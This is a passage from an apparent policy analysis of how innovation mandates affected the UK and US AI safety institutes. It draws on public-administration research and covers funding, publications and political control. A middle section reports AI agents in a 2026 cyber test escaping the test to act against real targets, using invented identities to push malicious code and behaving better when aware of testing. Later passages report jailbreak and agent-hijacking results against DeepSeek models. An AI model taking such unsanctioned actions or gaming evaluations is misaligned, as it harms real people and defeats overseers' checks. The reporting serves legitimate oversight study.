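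One possible reason for the performance gap is goal ambiguity, meaning unclear priorities. Carrigan measured it with government surveys from 2006 and 2008, each completed by more than 200,000 federal employees. About 29% of staff in mixed agencies strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals and priorities, compared with 32% in other agencies. When he took these answers into account, the gap shrank by only about 14%, from 9.5 points to 8.2. The answers had no clear effect when he compared agencies within the same department.

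Staff confusion, at least as measured by this question, is therefore only a small part of the explanation. An employee can know exactly how their work serves the agency's goals and still need information from a colleague working toward a different goal.

*Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), Carrigan's later article in *Public Administration Review*, found that agencies with more programmes performed worse, largely because they were more likely to have to both support and restrain the same people or companies. This conflict made staff less certain about priorities, which helped to explain the poorer performance.

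Of Carrigan's results, this one most directly supports critics of innovation mandates. It also suggests that the details of a mandate matter, particularly whether its goals apply to the same companies. CAISI must evaluate developers' models for dangers while acting as the industry's main point of contact in government, so it has to support and restrain the same companies. A body that tested developers' models and helped hospitals use AI would deal with two different groups, so its staff would face a direct conflict less often.

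### What the scores leave out

The results score excludes the parts of the rating about management and planning, but it still doesn't measure safety. A programme scores well if it meets its goals, which may be modest. An agency could complete all its planned inspections while the industry became more dangerous. The scores are particularly unhelpful for judging how well a regulator prevents rare disasters, since it can perform badly for years before one happens.

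The raters also had a stake in the results. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out in a review of Carrigan's later book that the executive branch was grading its own programmes. Agencies with a more conservative reputation scored higher under this Republican administration. Scores for agencies about as far apart politically as the Departments of Labor and the Interior differed by around 11 points, more than the gap between mixed agencies and the rest. Carrigan adjusted for political leaning and argued that several layers of review and an appeals process made arbitrary scores less likely.

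A more serious problem is that politicians don't assign tasks to agencies at random. They may give an agency several jobs because the underlying problem is hard, and the agency would then score badly however it was organised. Carrigan considered whether poor performance leads to reorganisation, and reasoned that if governments had already split up the worst mixed agencies, the true harm from mixing would be larger than his estimate. That argument doesn't address differences in difficulty, which could make mixing look more harmful than it is. The comparison within departments helps only if agencies in the same department have similarly hard jobs.

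It is also unclear whether regulation is especially hard to combine with other work. Carrigan tested six other kinds of programme and found a statistically significant penalty only for agencies that mixed services delivered directly by federal employees with other work. But the estimated penalty for mixing loan programmes with other work was 7.7 points (standard error 6.7), not much smaller than the penalty for regulation. With so few agencies, the test could easily miss a real effect of that size.

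### The Minerals Management Service

The MMS had three jobs that seemed to conflict: leasing seabed to oil companies, regulating the safety of their drilling, and collecting the government's share of oil and gas income. In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig led to a spill of about 4.9 million barrels of oil. A month later, the Interior Secretary announced he would break up the agency because its missions conflicted.

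There was plenty of evidence that the agency was too close to the industry. Government investigators found that staff in a Louisiana office overseeing drilling had accepted lunches, tickets to sports events, and hunting and fishing trips from offshore operators. An employee there told them that "almost all of our inspectors have worked for oil companies". Some of the agency's scientists said that managers routinely overruled them when their studies pointed to environmental risks.

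Carrigan asked whether the MMS's structure had caused its lax regulation, and he was unconvinced by the usual explanation that collecting revenue had corrupted it. The revenue and offshore groups hardly worked together. The revenue staff were mostly accountants and business specialists in Colorado, while most of the engineers and scientists who dealt with offshore drilling worked in Louisiana. Their computer systems were not fully linked. Auditors reported in 2008 that when oil companies corrected their production figures, the offshore group didn't pass the corrections on to the revenue staff, who needed them to check payments.

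Carrigan also reasoned that if the agency had sacrificed safety to collect money, it should at least have been good at collecting money. Its reputation suggested that it wasn't. From 1986 to 2009, Congress's auditors published 34 reports mainly about its revenue collection and only seven mainly about its offshore work.

This argument is weaker than the evidence of separation. Auditors could easily count missing revenue, but they had no comparable figure for an unsafe well that hadn't yet failed. The small number of reports on offshore drilling may show only that Congress was paying attention to the money, and Carrigan himself cautioned that a low number of spills could hide serious problems.

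Budget and staffing figures give the third view better support. The budget for offshore work fell by 38% after inflation in the 15 years to 1997, and the part for regulation fell by 24%. Over the same period, revenue staff grew by 48%. Congress appears to have responded to complaints about revenue collection by moving resources towards it. After 1997, when Congress let the agency use part of the rent from leases to fund its main offshore work, offshore budgets recovered but staff numbers did not. Congress could have left a separate safety regulator short of money and staff in the same way.

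Leasing and safety regulation are a harder case, because one division did both and its staff worked closely together. Carrigan accepted that development could therefore override safety, but he attributed the agency's choice to favor development mainly to political and public pressure. From the mid-1990s, politicians and much of the public wanted more domestic oil to reduce dependence on foreign supplies. The Cato Institute adds that Congress nearly abolished the MMS a little over a decade after its creation. After a 1995 law on deepwater royalties, the agency could secure its future by leasing more of the seabed and bringing in revenue.

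Even with that pressure, the combined structure may still have been partly to blame. Politicians who wanted more drilling could push for it through the agency's leasing role, and the officials they pushed also supervised safety. A regulator with no leasing role might have found it easier to resist, or the same politicians might have cut its budget and appointed a friendlier director. One agency's history can't show which would have happened. The case is therefore good evidence against blaming revenue collection for the spill, but much weaker evidence that combining leasing with safety did no harm.

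### Why politicians combine conflicting jobs

Governments keep creating agencies with mixed mandates despite their poor average performance. One explanation is that politicians choose agencies carelessly, because voters notice a new law much more than which agency carries it out. Another, from the political scientist Terry Moe, is that politicians sometimes make agencies inefficient on purpose, because slow agencies are easier for them to control.

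Carrigan's own explanation distinguishes goals from tasks, because two goals can conflict even when the work for each depends on the other. Before 1982, the Bureau of Land Management leased the seabed and the US Geological Survey supervised the leases. A congressional committee complained that dividing the work had often led to "neglect, duplication, and turf wars", and supported moving both jobs to the new MMS. A single environmental study could then inform decisions about where to lease and how to regulate.

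The new agency, the MMS, kept revenue collection apart from offshore work for the opposite reason. Scientists had dominated the Geological Survey and neglected revenue collection, so the MMS gave that job to a separate group of financial specialists. This protected revenue collection from neglect but made production data harder to share. Separating functions within an agency can therefore reduce conflict between its goals, but it can also lose some of the benefit of having one agency.

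Carrigan (2017), in *Structured to Fail?*, the book that grew out of the dissertation, argues that politicians can still have good reason to combine two jobs in one agency when the gain from coordination is larger than the loss from unclear priorities. Whether it is depends partly on how much they value each goal and whether outside events push the two goals in the same direction. In Carrigan's formal model, a combined agency can disappoint even if its officials want exactly what the politicians want, because the officials are uncertain about how to balance the goals.

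This theory partly supports the view that promotion can strengthen protection. That view corresponds to the case in the multitask model where work on one task makes the other easier. An AI institute's test can help a developer fix a flaw and help the government judge the danger, so separating those tasks could mean testing the same model twice. The argument is much weaker for tasks that share little information, such as attracting investment and looking for ways to misuse a model.

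A poor average score is not enough to justify splitting an agency. Mixed agencies perform worse on average than single-purpose ones, but separate agencies might do the same interdependent work even worse. To find out, researchers would have to compare both arrangements for the same work.

### What a study of AI bodies would need

There are too few AI bodies for researchers to repeat Carrigan's comparison on them. If their scores varied as much as those of his agencies, a study would need nearly 80 bodies with an innovation mandate and as many without one to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a nine-point gap.

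Comparing the same bodies' records from before and after each change of mandate would be more practical. For evaluation institutes, researchers could count the models tested and the risks covered, and measure how often a serious finding led to a fix and how long the fix took. They would also need to record the difficulty of the tests and any changes in staff, access and legal powers. The EU is the closest thing to a larger sample of regulators, because authorities in 27 member states apply the same AI Act under different parent departments.

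People outside the government concerned should do the scoring. They would need confidential access to unpublished findings, because otherwise an institute that hid its failures could score better than one that reported them. They should judge the quality of the tests as well as whether the institute met its own targets, since ministers could set easy targets.

Researchers should also classify each task by whom it supports and whom it restrains, because the 2018 article suggests that this matters more than the number of tasks. They could then ask testers in staff surveys which task comes first when tasks conflict. Carrigan's survey question measured whether employees understood their agency's priorities, so a tester who knew that growth came first could still report understanding them.

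## What changed at the UK institute after it dropped the word safety

AISI's renaming in February 2025 lets readers compare its funding, staff, research topics and findings before and after it received an innovation mandate.

### What ministers announced

The institute's new name included "security", not "innovation", and the tasks announced with it were protective. According to the UK government's press release of 14 February, AISI would open a criminal misuse team to study AI-enabled crime with the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry. The team's subjects would include AI-made images of child sexual abuse. AISI would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory to assess the risks of frontier models.

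Kyle said the change would help to "unleash AI and grow the economy", and in his next sentence he said the institute's work "won't change". Both statements could be true if growth was a new justification for the same work. AISI's parent department kept the promotional work. Its Sovereign AI unit had negotiated the Anthropic agreement, which covered the use of AI in public services and scientific research. The government said it would seek similar agreements with other leading AI companies.

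Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons committee on science and technology. He wrote that other programmes in his department were dealing with bias, including one that funds technical ways to reduce discrimination by AI. He had told AISI to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". He also warned that AI models might become dangerous without people directing them, which most people would associate with safety.

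Officials and ministers disagreed on how much had changed. Kyle told Parliament that the new name reflected what the team had always done, but Adam Beaumont (2025), then the institute's director, wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that AISI had "shifted to a clearer, more focused remit". Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* called the change a significant shift in the institute's mission.

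### Money, staff and subjects

AISI grew after the renaming.

| Measure | Before February 2025 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | An initial £100 million in 2023 | £66 million a year by June 2026, with another £120 million announced that October |
| Technical staff | More than 30 researchers (May 2024) | More than 100 (2026) |
| Posts on its blog | 25 in 12 months | 72 in 20 months |
| Posts labelled "control" | None | 4 |
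| Posts labelled "human influence" | 1 | 4 |

The annual figure comes from AISI's *About* page. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion article, adds that the government gave the institute £240 million in 2025, which would last about three and a half years at that rate. The £100 million of 2023 was not an annual budget, so these sums can't be used to calculate how fast funding grew, but they show no sign that ministers cut the institute's funding after giving it the task of supporting economic growth. Ministers gave more to promoting AI, as Lloyd (2026), in *New Businesses*, told Parliament that the government had allocated up to £500 million to the Sovereign AI unit.

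The posts listed on AISI's *Blog* roughly show what the institute worked on. Before the renaming, three of them dealt with safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe in a particular setting. That label disappeared four days before the institute dropped "safety" from its name, although a May 2025 post still presented an example of a safety case. Research on control, meaning ways to oversee AI systems that may not behave as intended, became a regular subject only after the renaming. AISI also started the Alignment Project, which funds outside research on making AI behave as intended, and in February 2026 it announced 60 grants from a total of £27 million.

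The AI Security Institute's May 2025 research agenda covered six kinds of risk: cyberattacks, dual-use science, crime, autonomous systems, society's resilience to AI, and AI's influence on people. The institute later advertised for a new team to study how AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, could cause harm. Several of these subjects go beyond hacking and terrorism.

The criminal misuse team has a smaller public record than its prominence in the announcement suggested. In July 2025 it had not yet decided how to intervene against AI-enabled crime, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025). By late October 2026, only three of the 72 posts were mainly about crime other than hacking. The team may have done more in private with the Home Office.

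Research on AI's economic benefits is rarer still. Only one of the 72 posts is plainly about them. It reports a pilot study by AISI and the government's Future of Work Unit, published in February 2026, of how much AI models raise workers' productivity. If ministers wanted the institute's research to focus mainly on growth, they had made little progress after 20 months.

The renaming had more effect on how the government described the institute's research than on the research itself. In October 2024 the institute offered grants of up to £200,000 for work on "systemic AI safety". After the renaming it offered the same sum per project from a £5 million fund for research on AI misuse and the protection of critical systems. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* presented the fund as a way to raise public confidence and lead more of the economy to adopt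 AI. In 2026 the UK's AI minister was asked whether the government's modelling of frontier AI risks was adequate. He replied that the institute worked with security experts "to ensure AI technology delivers on its potential for UK growth" (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). In another answer that day, he described the institute's research on AI that might evade human control without mentioning the economy.

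### Bias and wider social harm

The clearest loss is work on bias. AISI had done some, and its February 2024 account of its testing methods included a demonstration of bias in AI models' output. No title on the institute's blog mentions bias before or after the renaming, so this was never a large programme. Ministers therefore closed off future work more than they ended existing work. The letter to Onwurah listed programmes that fund fairer AI and encourage its responsible use, but it did not name anyone who would test frontier models for discrimination.

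This loss fits the view that promoting AI weakens protection, because evidence that a model treats job applicants or patients unfairly could stop employers and hospitals from buying it. But American politics could explain it instead. Three days before the announcement, the UK had joined the United States in refusing to sign an international declaration on "inclusive" and "ethical" AI. Tech Brew's *Governments are backing off AI safety concerns* reports that Politico found new wording on the institute's website that matched themes in a speech by US vice-president J.D. Vance. Ministers who wanted to avoid a quarrel with Washington would have dropped bias and freedom of speech whether or not they cared about growth.

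AISI kept studying other social harms. In September 2025 it published a study of whether chatbots inform or misinform voters, and its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* that December had a chapter on AI's effects on society. It has also studied persuasion at length, including in a *Science* paper with more than 76,000 participants that examined what makes AI models persuasive. In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues, from AISI and the University of Oxford, reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI out-argued champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Such results are awkward for the whole industry because they strengthen the case for rules on political and commercial uses of chatbots, but they don't single out one company's product.

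In a House of Commons debate recorded by Westminster Brief, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds said that the institute's pre-release work had not stopped xAI's chatbot Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images. She used the case to argue for compulsory vetting of models. Her complaint supports the third view more than the first, since an institute devoted entirely to safety could not have blocked Grok either.

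### Findings that developers disliked

A critical report is good evidence of independence only if somebody had a reason to want it suppressed. AISI's best-known report of spring 2026 doesn't meet that condition, because its results, though alarming, supported Anthropic's own reason for holding back the model being tested. Anthropic had announced the model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April but kept it from general release because it feared the model would find and exploit weaknesses in the world's computer networks. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get the model for testing, and it published its results six days after the announcement, according to Satariano and Mozur in *مختبر بريطاني متطور يرصد المخاطر الكامنة في الذكاء الاصطناعي*. The model had improved on exercises in which it must find hidden data in a simulated network, and had improved significantly on simulated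 attacks with many steps.

The August 2026 incident report reflected worse on everyone involved, including AISI. Between 25 and 28 July, the institute had run one cyber test 122 times on seven frontier models. It gave them live internet access and switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from helping hackers. In 10 runs, an AI agent went outside the test and acted against real targets. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* reports that AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

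In the most serious case, an agent attempted a supply-chain attack, which hides malicious code in software that other people rely on. The agent tried to add such code to a public software project and invented several online identities to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it, but a human reviewer rejected the code. Agents also sent harmful files to real people and left behind login details that other agents found and used in later runs. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems, and it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. The institute published its report a week later.

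Both companies published their own accounts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirmed that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. AISI published an investigation on the same day, 23 October. Anthropic and AISI agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). But they disagreed on whether newer models had behaved better because of better training or because they knew they were being tested. The difference matters commercially, because a model that behaves well only when it notices a test has not become safer. AISI was publicly contradicting a company that has an economic agreement with the British government.

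A month earlier it had published a finding that was just as unwelcome to OpenAI. Its staff tested GPT-6 Astra in a full simulation of the internet services involved, so that nothing could reach real targets. The model carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the rate as 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off. AISI published this on 28 September, the same month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute. The timing suggests that officials were not softening their findings to protect their access.

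But OpenAI had begun releasing Astra on 3 September, so the first customers had the model for more than three weeks before they could read the result. OpenAI may have known the result earlier.

These reports concern American companies, so they don't show how AISI treats a developer with strong ties to Britain, such as Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. No title or summary on the institute's blog names a Google model as the subject of a test, before or after the renaming, although some studies cover several unnamed models. Satariano and Mozur report that AISI's staff found serious weaknesses in Google's Gemini, as in every leading model they had tested. The lack of a separate report on Gemini may reflect the terms of access or a choice to concentrate on the models most capable of hacking. This pattern predates the mandate, so it is not evidence that the mandate changed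 anything.

For much of what the institute finds, the public never learns which product was involved. Satariano and Mozur watched four of its experts bombard a chatbot with thousands of automated prompts until it gave instructions for making anthrax. Their newspaper, the *New York Times*, agreed to withhold the chatbot's name for security reasons. That was probably sensible, but readers can't tell whether the developer fixed the fault. Beaumont wrote that tests with OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed dozens of weaknesses in their safeguards against biological misuse, but didn't say how many each company had. If AISI became more reluctant to publish after February 2025, a count of its posts would not include the reports it held back.

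The public record also can't show what the institute would have done under its old name. AI models became much better at hacking in 2025 and 2026, and they began to misbehave in tests in ways evaluators could not ignore. Any competent institute would have published more alarming findings in those years, so the number of critical reports could have risen even if the mandate had made staff somewhat more cautious.

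### Agreements with AI companies

Beaumont wrote in December 2025 that the government's growth agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, a Canadian developer, all committed the company to work with AISI. Google DeepMind had agreed to share data and publish joint research with the institute, and Microsoft began to collaborate with it on testing in May 2026. This is some of the best evidence for the view that promotion helps protection, because officials courting the companies for economic reasons obtained promises of cooperation at the same time.

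The arrangement also gives the government more to lose from a quarrel, because a developer that resents a report can pull back from both testing and investment. In October 2026 the government announced a biosecurity programme that would get up to £200 million in credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026). Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records a minister telling the House of Lords that developers respected the institute and that this was "why it has early access". The minister did not say whether they respected it for its rigour or its discretion. Anthropic and OpenAI did not end their cooperation over the reports of August and September, which suggests that rigour was at least part of the reason.

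### The institute at the end of 2026

AISI no longer shares a department with the officials who court AI companies. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, disbanded the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* reports that AISI moved to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, while the Sovereign AI unit moved to a new business department. Months later, AISI's website still described it as part of the old department.

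The move only partly separated promotion from protection. Burnham has set up and chairs a cabinet committee to pursue AI's opportunities while managing its dangers, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. AISI therefore reports to an office whose head is responsible for both.

The institute's leadership also changed. Jade Leung, whose second job as the prime minister's AI adviser gave the institute much of its influence, left both full-time posts at the end of September for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) says she would stay on as vice-chair. By November the institute had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. In October, after Leung left her full-time posts, AISI received the additional £120 million reported in The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard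 against AI risks*, which suggests that its standing did not depend mainly on her.

The government also defended that money on growth grounds. HM Treasury wrote in *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) that spending on AI security would give investors confidence and help to drive adoption. techUK, which represents technology companies, had asked for more funding for AISI and welcomed the money as a win. The industry would hardly have lobbied to enlarge the institute if it had expected the institute to hold back its products. Companies may value the institute's expertise, or prefer a tester without legal powers to a regulator that has them.

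In late November AISI's directors gave Burnham the bluntest warning the institute has given as a public adviser. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes their letter as saying that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems. The directors also thought, with great uncertainty, that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to control them. Such a warning seems unlikely to help the government promote AI to British businesses.

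Burnham had asked the institute to publish the letter, and he quoted it to Parliament while calling for an international agreement on AI. The letter shows that officials with an innovation mandate can still give alarming advice, but because the prime minister wanted this advice in public, it doesn't show what would happen to a letter he preferred to keep private. AISI still has no statute, so its directors have no legal right to publish over a minister's objection, and a later prime minister could return the institute to a business department without a vote in Parliament.

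## What changed at the US institute after it became a centre for innovation

In late May 2025 the Trump administration planned to rename the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Safety and Leadership. An early draft of the press release gave it largely the same responsibilities as before, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). On 3 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a different name, CAISI, which left out the word "safety".

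### The tasks Lutnick set

Lutnick presented the center mainly as a way to promote American AI. He complained that officials had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations", and said the center would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation". The tasks the US Department of Commerce listed below his remarks were more protective.

| Task | Promotion or protection |
|---|---|
| Act as industry's main point of contact in government for testing and joint research | Both |
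| Write guidelines on AI security and help industry to develop voluntary standards | Both |
| Make voluntary agreements with developers and test models for national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons | Protection |
| Assess what American and foreign AI can do, how widely people use foreign AI, and the state of international competition | Mostly promotion |
| Look for security flaws, backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' AI | Protection, which also helps American competitors |
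| Develop and run tests with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies | Protection |
| Oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad and secure US dominance of international standards | Promotion |

The protective tasks are limited because the department told the center to focus on "demonstrable risks". Its list doesn't mention discrimination by AI or AI that evades human control. AISI also stopped working on bias in 2025, but it still studies loss of control.

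The tasks involving foreign AI give the center different incentives for different companies. Publishing a flaw in a Chinese model warns users and helps American developers win customers, so in the multitask model's terms, protection and promotion help each other. Publishing the same flaw in an American model also warns users but may reduce an American developer's sales, so the two goals can compete. If the mandate influences the center, its reports on Chinese models should be frequent and blunt, and its reports on American models rare or mild.

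### Reports on Chinese models

In his AI Action Plan of July 2025, President Trump told the center to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. On 30 September, it published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the center compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Some benchmarks were public, and the center had built others with universities and other agencies.

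The center concluded that DeepSeek lagged behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than those based on leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from a user's task. In a simulated environment, the diverted agents sent phishing emails and stole login details. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

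The gap between the DeepSeek and American models is large, and the center used the DeepSeek model that did best on this measure, so DeepSeek users had good reason to take the warning seriously. The 8% figure doesn't show that American models are safe, because a more determined attacker would try other techniques. AISI's staff have found serious weaknesses in every leading model they have tested.

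Lutnick used the results to advertise American products. He said in the announcement that "American AI dominates" and called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) noted that the report described Chinese models as "adversary AI".

The finding on performance depends on which American model is used for comparison. In December 2025 CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and published its scores next to those of the earlier models. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved. GPT-5 and Opus 4 were available only through their developers' services, while anyone could download the other three.

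| Benchmark | Better of GPT-5 and Opus 4 | OpenAI's gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| MMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 87.7 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 83.2 |
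| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 93.1 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 84.3 |

DeepSeek V3.1 beat gpt-oss, the American model that anyone could download, on six of the eight benchmarks, and Kimi K2 Thinking beat it on seven. The Chinese models lagged behind the best American ones, but a business that wanted to run a model on its own computers would have found them stronger than gpt-oss on most tasks, partly because gpt-oss is much smaller.

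The claim about cost has a similar weakness. It rests on one American model that cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. This shows that a customer could find a cheaper American model, but not that American models are generally cheaper.

The center published the scores that qualify its own headline, including some unflattering to OpenAI. Its promotional task shows in the choice of subject, the headlines and Lutnick's comments, but there is no sign that this task distorted the measurements.

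In May 2026 the center published an evaluation of another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, estimating that its capabilities were about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI (2026)). AISI then tested only the hacking ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2. According to *Import AI 465* (Clark (2026)), AISI found that the gap between models anyone can download and the best closed models had shrunk that year. The two results are compatible, because the center's estimate covered more than hacking and an eight-month gap can still be shrinking, though the American estimate alone did not show that trend.

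### What the public learned about American models

The institute was more open about American models under its old name. In late 2024, it published joint assessments with its British counterpart of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Under its new name, it published evaluations that included American models mainly for comparison with Chinese ones. In August 2026, NIST's list of its AI work included evaluations of DeepSeek's models and another Chinese model, but none that focused on an American model. The list was incomplete, since it left out the Kimi K2 Thinking evaluation.

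The center was still testing American models in private. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the center signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. They cover testing before and after release, and let officials from several agencies take part and test models on classified systems. NIST said the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, but few of the evaluations became public reports.

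Confidentiality may explain much of the difference. Developers often gave the center versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, so that it could measure what the models could do. A report on such a test could expose a company's trade secrets or help hackers. The center needed no permission to test and describe a Chinese model it had downloaded.

This explanation doesn't cover gpt-oss, which the center could also download. The center tested that model but published the scores only in its reports on Chinese models. The AI Action Plan had asked for such reports, so the center may have been following instructions.

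NIST said the new testing agreements built on earlier partnerships that the center had renegotiated to fit Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan. Outsiders can't easily tell what the renegotiation changed. Later in May, the Commerce Department removed a section about the three agreements from its website without explanation, according to Transformer.

Transformer reports that the documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by the center. The center may have found none because it had fewer staff than AISI, or because it was testing for something else. Testers who receive a model without safeguards can measure its dangerous abilities but can't find holes in the safeguards.

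### Standards for AI agents

The center's standards work combines promotion and protection more easily. Its AI Agent Standards Initiative aims to make agents secure and able to work with one another. Shared technical standards help companies sell agents, and security standards protect users.

This work is needed. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, 2026) that there was still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. Older tests check only the result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight, so they can miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way.

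In March 2026 the center also began working with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI while keeping data confidential. Such methods could make developers more willing to allow thorough tests, which supports the view that helping industry can improve oversight. An agreement with the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency, is riskier. NIST says the center will support evaluations when agencies buy AI. This could keep unsafe products out of government, but it would also give the center a stake in products it had helped approve.

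### How control moved towards the White House

In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns as the center's director after four days. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, described this as a change of plan about who would lead the center. Chris Fall took over the same month.

Reuters relayed a report by The Information, citing a senior Commerce official, that Lutnick, the minister responsible for the center, had invited two White House officials to help manage it at about that time. They were Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The White House's involvement therefore began months before the center's second renaming.

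On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) that it created a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic spying and cyber defence, decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before a wider release. The order states that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licensing system.

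The order gave the classified testing to the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency. Some officials thought it assigned work the center was already doing to a new group, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which drew on a *Wall Street Journal* report of 9 June. The *Journal* also reported that administration officials, including Cairncross, had told the center to pause its public reports while the government put the order into effect. The center could keep testing models internally.

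The instruction came amid concern that people could use advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Officials had some reason for secrecy, because a detailed account of what a model can do may help criminals choose which one to use. But a general ban on reports goes further than withholding dangerous details.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June to let the center publish as much as possible. He accepted that the NSA had an important role, but argued that open findings help American researchers and companies. He also valued the center's public comparisons with Chinese models. His press release presented the request as a way to keep America's competitive edge (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

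According to Transformer, the center had only a peripheral role in that summer's export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and in the government's decisions to delay and then approve OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, were the ones who pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access to its models.

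Fall resigned on 20 July, three months after taking over. A Commerce official told Axios (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*) that his appointment had always been temporary, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head. He was still doing both jobs in November.

By 1 August the administration had finished its framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models, a White House official told Semafor. The White House wouldn't say whether it planned to publish the framework. Officials had described the halt in the center's reports as a pause while they carried out the June order, but the reports did not resume after the framework was finished. The officials may have had other parts of the order in mind.

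### The second renaming

The autumn renaming changed the center's work less than these events did. By the day after Trump's order of 29 September, NIST had retitled its general page on AI *Super intelligence*, and the center soon became CAISSI.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026), the force's leader, Jay Clayton, who also oversees the US intelligence agencies, reports to Trump and Wiles. Trump said the group would ensure that America continued to lead the world in AI, which means the center's political superiors have their own aim of promoting the technology.

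The center's role also became less clear as developers promised to work with independent auditors. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on civil rights and technology, asked what government testing was for if the largest companies were setting up their own evaluation systems or hiring outside evaluators. But a company can end a private evaluator's work, so public testers could still provide a check that it doesn't control.

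The October plan called for three senior officials to move from the center to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. By 8 November, former officials were describing only an informal reporting arrangement, and the center was still part of NIST.

### A Chinese model assessed during the halt

The center published at least one model evaluation after the June instruction. On 23 July, it and UK AISI released a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot AI, which planned to make it free to download within days. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two main tests.

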